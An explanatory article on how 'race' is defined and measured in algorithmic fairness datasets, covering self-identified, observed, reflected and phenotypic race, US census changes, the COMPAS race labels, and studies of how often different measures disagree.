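# Self-identified, observed, phenotypic and reflected race in fairness research

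## What can "race" mean in a dataset?

Fairness research examines whether automated systems, such as hiring software, face recognition or the risk scores that courts consult, treat groups of people differently. A study of racial fairness usually starts from a dataset with one row per person and a column headed "race". That column can hold the box a person ticked on a form, the guess of a police officer or an interviewer, or a rating of how dark the person's skin is. Sociologists call these dimensions of race, meaning the distinct things the word can refer to for a single person. For many people the dimensions agree, so it hardly matters which one the column holds, but for others they differ.

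*Measuring the diverging components of race* (Campbell, Bratter and Roth, 2016) gives the example of Raquel, a Dominican woman in New York with light skin and European features. She identifies as Black because she has some African ancestry. Her Latino neighbours may see her as Dominican, her White employers as Latina, and strangers as White. Researchers could therefore record her race differently without making a clerical error. One who asked Raquel would write "Black", one who worked from her photograph would probably write "White", and one who asked her boss would write "Latina", which many forms treat as an ethnicity rather than a race.

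Most social scientists describe race as socially constructed, meaning that people drew the lines between races and could have drawn them elsewhere. According to the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), members of a society sort one another into categories by features such as skin colour and hair texture, or by the features of their ancestors, and then think about and treat the categories differently. The categories need not match any biological division. The report cites a genetic study of 1,056 people from 52 populations, in which differences within populations made up 93 to 95 per cent of the variation. The categories can also change quickly. The 1930 US census had a separate racial category for Mexicans, but after the Mexican government protested, enumerators in 1940 listed most of the same people as White. Race still has real effects, because employers,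 doctors, landlords and police officers act on the categories, and their actions shape who gets work, care, housing and wealth.

### The dimensions and how researchers measure them

The best-known list of dimensions comes from the sociologist Wendy Roth, who distinguished racial identity, self-classification, observed race, reflected race, phenotype and racial ancestry in *The multiple dimensions of race* (2016). Roth argued that scholars who write "race" for all six are comparing several correlated variables, and that their choice of variable can change how much inequality they find. Hanna, Denton and colleagues brought five of the six into the study of automated systems in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), as part of a wider criticism that the field treats race as a fixed personal attribute. The table below condenses their version.

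| Dimension | What it is | Usual way to measure it | Outcomes it suits, on this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | A person's own sense of their race, without preset options | Open-ended question | Voting, political mobilisation, assimilation, social networks, attitudes, decisions about where to live |
| Self-classification | The box or boxes a person ticks on a form | Closed question with fixed categories | Demographic change, vital statistics, rates of disease |
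| Observed race, appearance-based | The race another person infers from looks alone | Interviewer classifies at first sight | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Observed race, interaction-based | The race another person infers after contact, from cues such as language, accent or surname | Interviewer classifies after talking to the person | Discrimination in jobs and housing, discrimination by accent |
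| Reflected race | The race a person believes others take them to be | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination, how people come to identify as they do |
| Phenotype | Physical features associated with race | Interviewer's rating, or a scale of skin colour or another feature | Discrimination, socioeconomic gaps, segregation, criminal justice, health care |

The last column is based on the idea that somebody's decision produces the outcome, so the measure should capture what that person knew or believed about race. In housing, for example, where a family looks for a home depends partly on their racial identity, which affects which neighbourhoods feel like theirs. Whether a landlord then lets them a flat depends on what race the landlord takes them to be. A study of segregation may need to measure both. The pairings are a guide to choosing a measure, and researchers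 still have to check whether their choice predicts the outcome better than the alternatives.

Self-identified race includes both racial identity, which is how people describe their own race, and self-classification, which is the race they select on a form. The two can differ because forms offer fixed options. Roth interviewed 60 Dominican and Puerto Rican migrants in New York and 60 people who had never left the Dominican Republic or Puerto Rico. Many of them, Roth reports in The Society Pages' *creating a latino race*, named their nationality when asked for their race. Gregorio, a Dominican taxi driver, said his race was Dominican. Others explained that words like *blanco* and *negro* described only skin colour, while race meant the mixture of European, African and Indigenous ancestry shared by the whole nation. A census form with boxes for White and Black has no box for that answer, and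 about 40 per cent of Latinos in the censuses before Roth's essay marked "Other". An analyst who has only the form responses cannot tell how each person would describe their race in their own words.

Observed race, which many studies call perceived race, depends partly on when the observer decides. Yesenia, one of Roth's interviewees, described dark-skinned Puerto Ricans stepping into a lift where other passengers take them for Black Americans. As soon as someone addresses them in English, they answer in Spanish. An interviewer recording their race would have written "Black" before they spoke and might well have written "Latino" afterwards. What the observer knows probably also explains part of Raquel's case, since strangers see only her face, while an employer also knows her name and has heard her speak. Observers also differ from one another, so a column of observed race is hard to interpret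 without knowing who the observers were and what information they had.

Some surveys record both observed and self-identified race. In a report on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, NORC compared the race that interviewers recorded, and how certain they felt, with the race that respondents gave for themselves. Campbell and colleagues point out that the survey's main race variable, which covers all years, first recorded the interviewer's observation and later recorded self-identification. Someone who relies on the column heading could miss this switch, and a trend line that spans it combines changes in the population with the effect of measuring race differently.

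Reflected race is easy to confuse with self-identification because the same person answers both questions, but the question about reflected race asks how they think others see them. Carla, a Dominican lawyer in Roth's study, had thought of herself as White and believed that her identity card at home listed her as White. At her university in the United States, she called campus security for an escort and described herself and her friend as one White woman and one Black woman. The friend, who was also Dominican but had been in the country longer, laughed and asked whether Carla really thought she was White. Carla came to believe that she was not. Her account of her own race changed along with her beliefs about how Americans saw her, and reflected race is suited to studying this kind of process. A survey of reflected race would record such beliefs even when they are wrong, as when someone thinks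 strangers see them as White but most do not.

Phenotype covers skin tone, hair texture and colour, eye colour, and the shape of the nose and lips. Interviewers often rate these features, but respondents can also rate their own. Pew Research Center (2021) showed Latino adults ten skin colours, from fair to dark, and asked which best resembled theirs. Such a scale can capture colourism, which is discrimination by skin shade, including among people in the same racial category. Two women who both tick "Hispanic" may be treated quite differently, but a dataset that records only racial category gives them the same value. Hanna and colleagues therefore assign phenotype the same outcomes as observed race but note that its measurement need not be limited to discrete groups.

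Social judgement can influence even phenotype, the seemingly objective dimension, when a person rates it. Campbell and colleagues describe an experiment by Garcia and Abascal in which people rated the same individuals' skin as significantly darker when those individuals had a distinctively Latino name.

The other dimensions of race are also interrelated. Phenotype and reflected race influence how people identify, though they don't fully determine it. Hanna and colleagues also cite research in which people's self-identification shifted with their arrest records and class position. If an arrest can change the race a person reports, then a study that uses self-identified race to explain arrests has part of the causal order backwards.

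Racial ancestry, the sixth item on Roth's list, is missing from the table because Hanna and colleagues left it out. Geneticists, biomedical researchers and sociologists of science had objected to using "race" as a name for genetic ancestry in medical research. Other scholars had criticised consumer ancestry tests for how they affect people's ideas of racial and ethnic identity, because customers still read the results as statements about race even though genomics researchers warn against it. The omission avoids lending support to a biological notion of race, but it also makes some people's beliefs about race harder to record. Raquel identifies as Black because of her African ancestry, and several of the Puerto Ricans and Dominicans Roth interviewed defined race as ancestry. A dataset built on the five remaining dimensions would capture such beliefs only indirectly, through the identities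 people report.

### How the US census changed what it measured

Many American datasets copy their racial categories from the census, which has itself changed which dimension of race it records. Through 1950, enumerators classified most people by observation, as Scommegna writes for the Population Reference Bureau. But ancestry and local reputation also affected these supposedly visual classifications. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Measuring America*, the 1930 instructions told enumerators to record a person of mixed White and Black descent as "Negro" however small the Black share. A person of White and American Indian descent could count as White if the Indian share was very small or if the community regarded them as White. The 1950 instructions, published by the census data archive IPUMS, let enumerators assume that everyone in a family shared the race of whoever answered the questions,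 unless they learned otherwise. Enumerators had to ask about lodgers and servants, on the reasoning that they could not infer a maid's race from the housewife's.

In 1960 the Census Bureau made the post its main way of reaching households. According to the Bureau's *About the 1960 Decennial Census*, a questionnaire went to every occupied housing unit, the householder filled it in, and an enumerator collected it. In *Demographics and Race*, the sociologist C. Matthew Snipp says the Bureau wanted to save the expense of hiring thousands of enumerators. Hanna and colleagues set the change in the context of large undercounts of non-white people in 1950 and pressure from the civil rights movement. Cost and these pressures may all have played a part, but cost more directly explains the use of the post. It also fits the suggestion by Hanna and colleagues that the Bureau may not have realised how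 much it was changing.

Snipp, quoted by Hanna and colleagues, called the change a "fundamental redefinition of race". The wording on the form could stay much the same while the answers measured something different. Enumerators had relied on visible cues and rules about descent, whereas householders answered from their beliefs, feelings and attitudes about who they were. According to the National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Census* (1995), the older methods had also assumed that a certain amount of ancestry fixes a person's race, that an observer can identify it, that each person has only one, and that it stays the same in every situation throughout life. None of these assumptions was guaranteed to hold once people answered for themselves.

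The change of measure affected the counts very unevenly. Snipp finds little or no change in the numbers of Black and White Americans. The count of American Indians and Alaska Natives, however, rose from 357,000 in 1950 to 524,000 in 1960, a 47 per cent increase, and comparable or larger increases followed in later decades. Births in excess of deaths explain some of the growth, but Snipp attributes more of it to people whom earlier censuses had identified as White or Black and who now reported American Indian heritage. Reading the figures as a record of one stable population would therefore greatly overstate births. A change of measure can greatly alter the count of a small group even when it barely affects the largest ones.

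It seems safest to say that the census began moving to self-identification in 1960 and that the race column for that year mixes methods. The 1960 census report on the non-white population, which appears as Social Explorer's *Nonwhite Population by Race*, states that the data came from self-enumeration, direct interviews and observation by the enumerator. Enumerators still had rules for recording race by observation, such as classifying Puerto Ricans and Mexicans as White unless they were definitely of another race. *Modernizing the U.S. Census* and the National Research Council's *The 2000 Census* (2004) both date self-identification to 1970. Even a fully postal census does not record only self-identified race. One householder typically answers for everyone in the home, so a child's "self-identified" race is usually a parent's answer.

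### From a race column to a fairness result

Fairness studies use a dataset's race column for disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a system's performance or decisions separately for each group instead of as one overall figure. A fairness metric then compares the groups' results. Two of the most common metrics subtract one group's result from another's.

- **Difference in selection rates.** If an employer's software selects 30 of 100 White applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants, the rates are 30 and 20 per cent and the difference is 10 percentage points.
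- **Difference in false positive rates.** If a court's risk tool wrongly labels as high risk 80 of the 200 Black defendants who commit no new offence, and 50 of the 200 White defendants who commit none, the rates are 40 and 25 per cent and the difference is 15 percentage points.

Both calculations use race only to assign each person to a group, but changing how people are assigned can change the result. Suppose that the applicants in the hiring example had reported their own race, and that ten of the 100 who identified as Black were people like Raquel, whom the employer would take for White. Suppose also that the software selected five of those ten. An auditor who regrouped everyone by observed race would find that it selected 15 of 90 Black applicants, or about 17 per cent, and 35 of 110 White applicants, or about 32 per cent. The difference would grow from 10 points to 15, although the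 software's decisions had not changed. If the software had rejected all ten and the original selection rates had stayed the same, regrouping would have shrunk the difference to about 5 points. Whether the difference grows or shrinks depends on how often the software selected the people whose self-identified and observed race disagree, and the size of the change depends on how many of them there are.

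## Which kind of race do fairness studies use, and why did critics object?

The best-known dispute in fairness research concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program's false positive rate in Broward County, Florida, was higher for Black defendants than for White ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended it with a reanalysis of ProPublica's data, and researchers have argued since about which fairness metric to use. They have paid far less attention to the race data. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, point out that COMPAS did not take race as an input. Race entered the dispute only when analysts grouped defendants using labels from the Broward County Sheriff's Office.

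The labels were African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. They look like census categories, except that Hispanic is listed as a race and Pacific Islanders are left out. Jeff Larson, one of ProPublica's journalists, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. Police forces record race in different ways. They may ask the person, copy state records or have staff judge by appearance. Pamela Oliver, a sociologist who studies incarceration in Wisconsin, told them that the same person's race can differ between records even within one jurisdiction.

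If the defendants reported their own race, ProPublica's figures compare people who call themselves Black with people who call themselves White. This helps show which communities the program's errors affect. It is less useful for showing whether police behaviour contributed to those errors, because officers act on the race they see. A man who identifies as Black but whom officers take for White would count as Black in the audit, though the police may have stopped him no more often than they stop White men. If arrests can change the race people report, some defendants may also be in the "Black" group partly because of the same record that raised their risk scores. Benthall and Haynes note that other researchers attribute such shifts in reported race to measurement error, so this problem is possible but not established.

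If officers assigned the labels, the figures compare people whom officers took to be Black with people whom they took to be White. That suits a study of how unequal policing affects risk scores, although the officer who filled in the jail form may not have made the arrest, and may already have known the person's name and record. Hispanic defendants would be the hardest to classify. Officers might differ, for example, on whether to record a dark-skinned Puerto Rican as "African-American" or "Hispanic".

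The gap between Black and White defendants would probably appear whether race was observed or self-identified. When the census moved to self-identification, the totals for Black and White Americans hardly changed, which suggests that the two methods usually agree about those groups. However, stable totals can hide people who switched categories in opposite directions. Figures for Hispanic defendants are much less reliable.

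### The case against a single race variable

Hanna and colleagues used the COMPAS labels to introduce a broader argument against treating race as a fixed attribute. They see race as a relation between groups, maintained by institutions, so a person's category can depend on the place, the period and who is doing the classifying. "Race" therefore covers several variables, and their table pairs each of these dimensions with different outcomes. A researcher who picks a dimension unconnected to the process under study may misstate a racial disparity or, at worst, understate it.

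A case like Raquel's makes it hard to dispute that race involves several variables, but it is less certain which dimension suits which outcome. Hanna and colleagues cite Howell and Emerson's comparison of five ways to measure race, each of which gave a different picture of American inequality. This supports Hanna and colleagues' view that the choice of measure matters. But the measure that explained most of the variation in income, housing and health was self-identified race in five categories, whereas Hanna and colleagues' own table lists socioeconomic gaps and segregation under observed race and phenotype. One study cannot overturn the pairings, but it is a reason to test them. A mismatched measure can also exaggerate a disparity instead of hiding it, as in the hiring example.

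Their recommendations begin before any measurement, with the question of whether an analysis needs to divide people by race at all. They give the example of a survey by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of 13 American jurisdictions that used predictive policing, meaning software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved. In nine of them, the software took in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Nobody needed a race column to see the problem. Where researchers do need one, Hanna and colleagues ask them to

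- state their definitions, categories and method of measurement, and the reasons for them
- collect more than one measure of race if possible
- treat the measurement of race as an empirical problem in its own right
- start from the harms that the affected groups themselves describe, for instance by involving them in the research.

### Measurement and politics

Hanna and colleagues also object to fairness metrics themselves, on the ground that they treat groups as interchangeable. Demographic parity, one of the simplest, requires the difference in selection rates to be zero:

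P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Here Ŷ = 1 means that the system selects the person, and A is the person's group. Swapping the two groups does not change the condition, so it does not distinguish people whose grandparents could not legally buy a house in most of the city from people whose grandparents could. Hanna and colleagues conclude that such metrics aim for sameness across groups while ignoring the hierarchy between them.

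Treating racial groups symmetrically has a reasonable defence. Many people understand non-discrimination as a rule that protects members of every race alike, and analysts can still use history to interpret any gap they find. Hanna and colleagues support disaggregated evaluation, which compares numerical results across groups, to describe what a system does, but they object to treating an equalised statistic as the goal.

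Their paper makes two separable claims, one about measurement and one about politics. The measurement claim is that researchers should know which dimension of race a column records and choose one that fits their question. Even someone who thinks fairness requires only equal error rates has good reason to accept this, since the error rates depend on who is in each group. The political claim is that racial classification has always served some purpose, often domination, and that equalising a statistic leaves the underlying hierarchy in place. Someone can believe this and have little interest in better race columns. J. Khadijah Abdurahman, whom Hanna and colleagues quote with approval, objects to putting people in cages at all, and auditing COMPAS more carefully would not resolve that objection. Researchers can test the measurement claim by recording race in several ways and comparing the results,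 while the political claim depends on history and moral argument.

### Could a system find the relevant groups for itself?

Benthall and Haynes had proposed a more radical remedy a year earlier. They argued that a system that ignores race will learn and reproduce the inequalities in its data, while one that uses racial categories, even to correct an injustice, helps to reify them, making a human invention seem like a fact of nature. In their account, the categories persist because people assign one another to races, then live, study and work apart. The separated groups have unequal chances, and this inequality makes the categories look real to the next generation.

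They suggested interrupting the cycle at segregation. Sociologists often measure segregation with the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ | wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B |

For each neighbourhood i, the formula takes the difference between the share of the city's White residents who live there (wᵢ/W) and the share of its Black residents who do (bᵢ/B). D is half the sum of the sizes of these differences. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, and the first is home to 80 per cent of White residents and 30 per cent of Black residents. The difference is 50 percentage points in each neighbourhood, so D is 0.5. It would be 0 if both groups were spread in the same way and 1 if they never shared a neighbourhood.

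The index needs racial labels to start with, and Benthall and Haynes wanted to avoid them. They proposed describing each resident by features connected with appearance, class and ancestry. Unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns without labels from a human, would then find the features that separate one neighbourhood's residents from another's. The same could be done with social networks. The resulting "race-like" groups would replace the race column in a fairness metric. They would fit local conditions and change as the population changed, so nobody would have to apply American categories in a country where they make no sense.

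Hanna and colleagues liked the attention to a particular kind of inequality but rejected replacing race, for three reasons. People already believe in race and act on it, so measuring a substitute avoids the problem. Groups derived from housing patterns may mean little in a courtroom, school or workplace. And people would interpret the new categories as races anyway, as they do with ancestry tests.

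The first objection seems decisive for studies of discrimination. An employer who turns away Black applicants responds to what he takes their race to be, and an algorithm's cluster might include both people he rejects and people he would hire. The proposal is more useful where the concern is segregation itself. Running it separately on data from schools or workplaces would partly meet the second objection, though it would produce different groups each time. The third is difficult to answer because Benthall and Haynes suggest taking information about appearance from photographs, and groups formed partly by appearance would be easy to mistake for races.

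In the same paper, Benthall and Haynes make a more modest suggestion that has held up better, which is that every racial label in a dataset should come with a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. If Broward County had kept such notes, Larson could have answered the question.

### What fairness papers report about race

The critics based their complaint on their reading of the field. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) checked their complaint by counting. They selected every paper from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of FAccT, the leading academic conference on fairness in automated systems, whose abstract concerned fairness, bias or discrimination and whose text discussed race. Removing five extended abstracts left 60 papers. Abdu read them line by line and recorded how each one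 defined racial groups and the reasons it gave.

Only 24 of the 60 papers used specific racial categories. Another 12 left the groups abstract, for users of the method to specify, and the other 24 discussed race without formalising it. The 24 papers with specific categories used 14 different schemes between them. Eleven divided people into Black and White, the most common scheme, while eight used more than two groups and two used skin tone. No paper used the exact categories of the US census. Only three explained how they handled multiracial people. One labelled them "mixed", one put them under "other" and one left them out.

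Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any justification for their approach to race, including nine of the 24 with specific categories. Some of the reasons were about convenience. One team used a combined field for race and ethnicity because the Los Angeles City Attorney's office had organised its data that way. Another had no data on any sensitive attribute, so it treated groups as interchangeable and used the first two-valued variable in the dataset as a stand-in.

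These counts support the complaint that researchers rarely explain their categories. They give less support to the common criticism that the field simply borrows its idea of race from American anti-discrimination law, since fewer than half of the papers (27) described race in terms of legal protection. Abdu and colleagues also say that variety in the categories is not a fault in itself, because different problems can call for different groups. Their sample covers one conference in its early years, and some researchers may have explained their choices in supplementary files. The study records how researchers divided people into racial groups, but it does not count how many papers used self-identified race and how many used observed race. When a paper takes its labels from a dataset like COMPAS, even its authors may not know which kind they used.

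Researchers using COMPAS have grouped defendants differently even though the race labels come from the same source. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, found 69 publications that used the dataset, 59 of which gave enough detail to reconstruct how researchers had handled race. Of these, 38 dropped some racial groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept everybody as labelled. Fifty-three of the 59 ended up with only two groups. Apart from the one that kept the full data, no publication kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups. Much of this is because the groups are small, and an error rate for a few dozen people is unreliable, but dropping those people also means that nobody learns how the system treats them.

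There is little sign of rapid improvement. The main sample ended in 2021, so Simson and colleagues also examined 2023 papers from FAccT and a large machine-learning conference. Researchers were still using mostly the same datasets and protected attributes. COMPAS had fallen from about 25 to 12 per cent of dataset uses, while Folktables, a newer dataset, had risen to 16 per cent. Folktables comes from a Census Bureau survey, so its race data are at least known to come from what households report. But the 2023 check covered only which data researchers used, not whether they had begun to explain their racial categories. Abdu and colleagues, writing in 2023, thought FAccT had become more self-critical since its first years.

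### Do loose categories change the results?

Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, tested one consequence of vague categories. A label such as "non-White" might cover Black, Hispanic and Asian people in one dataset and only Hispanic people in another. Mickel used the COMPAS data to train six simple classifiers to predict reoffending, each on a different selection of racial groups, and tested all six on the same groups. None used race as an input. The table gives their false positive rates for Black and White defendants, with the difference calculated from Mickel's figures.

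| Groups in the training data | Black defendants (%) | White defendants (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 39.7 | 15.2 | 24.5 |
| Black and White | 41.0 | 15.6 | 25.4 |
| White, Hispanic and Other | 35.1 | 14.4 | 20.7 |
| White and Hispanic | 34.8 | 12.3 | 22.5 |
| Black, Hispanic and Other | 41.3 | 16.5 | 24.8 |
| Black and Hispanic | 41.6 | 16.9 | 24.7 |

In this experiment, overall accuracy stayed between 67.4 and 68.0 per cent, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have seen no reason to prefer one classifier over another. But the false positive rate for Black defendants varied by almost seven points depending on the choice of groups. The difference between Black and White defendants varied by about five points, though it stayed above 20 throughout.

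Results for smaller groups are less reliable. Accuracy for Hispanic defendants ranged from 61.8 to 64.7 per cent, but the published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 100 Hispanic people, in which case the range would reflect a difference of only three correct predictions. Each person also kept the same race label throughout, so the experiment shows the effect of including different people in the training data. It does not show what would happen if the county had asked defendants for their race instead of looking at them, or the reverse.

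Simson and colleagues found a larger effect in data on a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. They prepared the data in seven ways taken from published papers and ranked 13 models on each version. Rankings by predictive performance were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75. For rankings by a fairness metric the average was 0.04, so the fairest model in one version could be among the least fair in another. The groups were defined by age, job and marital status, and the versions differed in other ways besides their group definitions. The result is therefore a reason for caution about group definitions in general, but it doesn't provide an estimate for race.

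Mickel's remedy is CIRCSheets, a list of questions for people who build or reuse a dataset. The questions cover who decides each person's race, what happens to people who choose several categories, and whether the categories will make sense where others will use the data. The last question matters because the same label can mean different things in different places. "Black" can refer to Aboriginal people in Australia, and many people of mixed ancestry who would count as Black in the United States are classed as "coloured" in South Africa. Mickel filled in the sheet for COMPAS and answered that it is unclear who determined people's race. Using the sheet can prompt other counties to keep better records, but it cannot recover information that Broward County did not record.

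### Race, gender and age in the same formula

In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) argues that fairness research treats different kinds of identity as interchangeable, as well as different races. Technical papers often define A as a protected attribute, "e.g., race or gender", and then proceed as if the choice made no difference. Wang describes a widely used benchmark that took 16 stereotypes, such as the idea that women do not belong in science and engineering, and applied every one to every group. It therefore counted the statement that Asians do not belong in science as a stereotype, although the familiar stereotype is the opposite.

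These differences also affect measurement. Age changes predictably, so an old record is easy to update, but the race someone reports or appears to be may depend on the setting. Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups can be informative, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. Wang asks researchers to justify applying a method developed for one form of discrimination to another, but does not want a separate method for each, and accepts that a comparison of wages may work equally well for race, gender and disability. The request also applies to labels, because researchers whose data don't include race often get it by linking their data to another source, and the two sources may classify the same person differently.

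## How often do the measures disagree about the same person?

Most Americans report the same race that a stranger would record for them. The exceptions are mainly Hispanic, Native American and multiracial people, so the two measures are likely to disagree more often in a dataset that includes many people from these groups.

In 1996, the General Social Survey compared observed and self-identified race for half of its sample. According to *Measuring Race by Observation and Self-Identification* (Smith 1997), interviewers first coded each respondent as White, Black or Other without asking, and noted how sure they felt. They then asked, "What race do you consider yourself?" and, if the two codes differed, wrote down why. The codes matched for 94.5 per cent of respondents. Some mismatches came from missing codes, typing errors or people who rejected racial labels, several of whom gave their race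 as "human". Interviewer and respondent chose different races in only 3.3 per cent of cases. After excluding typing errors, Smith found only one respondent who was Black by one measure and White by the other.

Hispanic respondents accounted for 61 per cent of the cases in which the interviewer and the respondent gave different races. Among people who named only one ancestry, the two answers differed for 35.5 per cent of Hispanics and 4.8 per cent of others. Often the interviewer had written "White" for someone who answered "Hispanic", either because of the person's looks or because the interviewer considered Hispanic an ethnicity rather than a race. Interviewers disagreed with 3.7 per cent of respondents when they felt no doubt about the person's race, and with 24.2 per cent when they felt some.

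The agreement rate also depends on which measure is the starting point. Of the people interviewers coded as "Other", 94 per cent described themselves the same way. But interviewers agreed with little more than half of the people who called themselves Other, coding 74 of them as Other and 57 as White. Saperstein (2006), in *Double-Checking the Race Box*, found a similar split in General Social Survey data. Feliciano (2016), in *Shades of Race*, gives Saperstein's figures as over 97 per cent agreement for people who identified as Black or White and 50 per cent for everyone else. Saperstein also found that disagreement was related to age, education and how recently a person's family had immigrated. Switching measures therefore moves particular kinds of people between groups, and the differences may not average out.

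### Medical records and death certificates

Administrative records disagree more. In *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics*, Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues (2011) review several comparisons of medical and government records. One compared two sources of Veterans Administration data for the 36 per cent of patients whose race counted as known. Another compared Social Security records with a survey of people on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Those two sources both relied on people's own reports but used different codes.

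People cannot report their own race on their death certificates, as they can on most other records. *The Validity of Race and Hispanic Origin Reporting on Death Certificates*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2016, linked certificates to answers from earlier census and household surveys. Taking those answers as correct, the study found that certificates remained highly accurate for Black and White people but gave the wrong race for 40 per cent of American Indians and Alaska Natives. Smith notes that answers in the main survey used, like census answers, may come from someone else in the household.

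| Comparison | Black and White (% agreement) | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Veterans Administration sources, reviewed by Edgar and colleagues | over 90 | 65–85 | 65–85 | 23 |
| Social Security records and Medicare survey, reviewed by Edgar and colleagues | over 95 | 36 | 54 | 21 |
| Death certificates and earlier surveys, 1999–2011 | very high | 97 | 97 (with Pacific Islanders) | 60 |

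Funeral directors' habits probably explain part of the last figure. *Challenges with misclassification of American Indian/Alaska Native race and Hispanic ethnicity*, a study of workplace deaths in North Carolina, draws on informal conversations with funeral directors, which suggested that they record a Native identity only when they see an obvious sign of tribal membership. Otherwise, they may go by skin colour, clothing, tattoos or a Spanish-sounding surname. A review of such errors, *Misracialization of Indigenous people in population health and mortality studies*, finds that records mostly list Indigenous people as White or leave their race blank. Some deaths are therefore not counted as Indigenous, which makes Indigenous death rates come out too low. *Improving quality of mortality estimates among non-Hispanic American Indian and Alaska Native* (2026) describes linking death records from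 2020 to the Indian Health Service's patient register to find people whose certificates gave another race.

### Why the measures disagree

Observers find it harder to judge the race of people whose looks fall between the popular images of two races. Feliciano studied this with 4,676 profiles from the dating site Match.com, collected in 2011, of people living near Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta and New York. The daters had selected one or more races for themselves. At least seven students from a pool of 29 then judged each dater's race from the photographs alone, and Feliciano assigned the race that at least 60 per cent of them chose.

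By that rule, observers saw 98 per cent of daters who ticked only "Black" as Black, 93 per cent of those who ticked only "White" as White, and about 81 per cent of those who ticked only "Latino" as Latino. They usually saw multiracial daters as belonging to only one of the groups they identified with. Observers saw 59 per cent of those who identified as Black and White, and 74 per cent of those who identified as Black and Latino, as only Black. Of the daters who identified as White and Latino, observers saw 48 per cent as Latino, 22 per cent as White and 30 per cent as ambiguous or something else.

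Skin colour mattered far more than the shape of the nose or lips. In Feliciano's statistical model, observers had a 76 per cent chance of classifying someone who identified as Black and Latino as only Black, but an 8 per cent chance if the person had medium-toned skin. The same students rated both skin and race, and Feliciano acknowledges that some may have rated a person's skin as darker because they had already decided the person was Black. This would make skin colour seem to matter more than it does.

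Hispanic people's self-identified race is a poor guide to how they look. In *Racial Mismatch*, Roth (2010) drew on 60 interviews with migrants in New York. The migrants faced discrimination because of their looks, but their self-identification did not reliably indicate those looks, and many who gave their race as Hispanic would have passed as White or Black. Sixty interviews are too few to estimate a national rate, but Telles (2018) cites surveys with similar findings. These findings undermine a common assumption in segregation research that Hispanics who tick "Black" look Black and those who tick "White" look White. Differences in how countries classify race may contribute to the mismatch. In *Who Is Black, White, or Mixed Race?* (2014), a study of four Latin American countries, the share of the darkest-skinned people who identified as Black ranged from 50 per cent in the Dominican Republic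 to 90 per cent in Panama.

A second cause is differences between the lists of categories, which can produce disagreement even if nobody changes their mind about anyone's race. Observers' classifications matched Hispanic respondents' self-identification less often in the General Social Survey than in Feliciano's study, apparently in part because the survey's interviewers had no Hispanic option and Feliciano's student observers did. Edgar and colleagues review a comparison of community clinics in which patients' charts and the electronic system agreed for 87 per cent of people overall, with a range of 74 to 95 per cent across clinics. The researchers attributed this mainly to the forms, which offered between 10 and 39 labels.

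Observers also disagree with one another when they have the same evidence. Edgar and colleagues gave pairs of observers the records of 1,919 orthodontic patients in Albuquerque, including names, addresses and photographs. Agreement was high for African and European Americans and lower for the other groups. Agreement was 66 per cent overall in cases where at least one observer chose more than one race. Seven of the eight observers were European American, so the study could not show whether observers from other groups would have judged differently.

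Feliciano's students were more varied. The model predicts that a photograph would have a 45 per cent chance of counting as Latino if only men judged it, and a 20 per cent chance if only women did. Only five of the students were men, so the size of that difference is doubtful. The chance that a photograph counted as Black hardly varied with the observers' race or gender. A single annotator's label may therefore be adequate for some groups but unreliable for others.

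### Status cues

Clothing can affect observed race too. Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011), in *Looking the Part*, used software to blend White and Black faces in 13 steps and showed each face with either a business suit or a janitor's uniform. Participants classified each face as White or Black as quickly and accurately as they could. They chose "Black" more often when the face appeared with the uniform, and the difference grew as the face became more ambiguous.

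The effect of clothing was small. For a face that people call Black about 65 per cent of the time, the published estimates imply that replacing a suit with a janitor's uniform raises that figure by roughly four to six percentage points. In the second experiment, Freeman and colleagues tracked the path of the mouse participants used to answer. Even when people classified a face as White, the path bent further towards the "Black" button if the face was shown with a janitor's uniform than if it was shown with a suit. This is good evidence that clothing influences the judgement while people are making it, though the experiment allowed only two answers and used artificial faces.

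Something similar may happen with death records. Edgar and colleagues describe a study that compared the race medical examiners recorded with the race next of kin gave. Homicide victims had 2.4 times the odds of being recorded as Black on the death certificate, and people who died of cirrhosis, a liver disease often linked to drinking, had 2.9 times the odds of being recorded as Native American. The researchers suspected that stereotypes about violence and alcohol had influenced the records.

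### Do unemployment and prison change how people are classified?

Classifications also change over time, as when different employers report the same Brazilian worker's race or different officers record the same driver's. Pickett, Saperstein and Penner (2023) found that even General Social Survey interviewers did not always give the same answer when they stated their own race after each interview.

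The fullest record of such changes comes from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which began following 12,686 Americans aged 14 to 22 in 1979. In almost every round until 1998, interviewers asked each person about work, income and family, then classified them as Black, White or other. Saperstein and Penner (2012), in *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States*, found that 6 per cent of these classifications differed from the one in the previous round, and that a fifth of respondents were reclassified at least once. Interviewers' records of sex changed only 0.27 per cent of the time, so careless form-filling is unlikely to explain all the changes in race.

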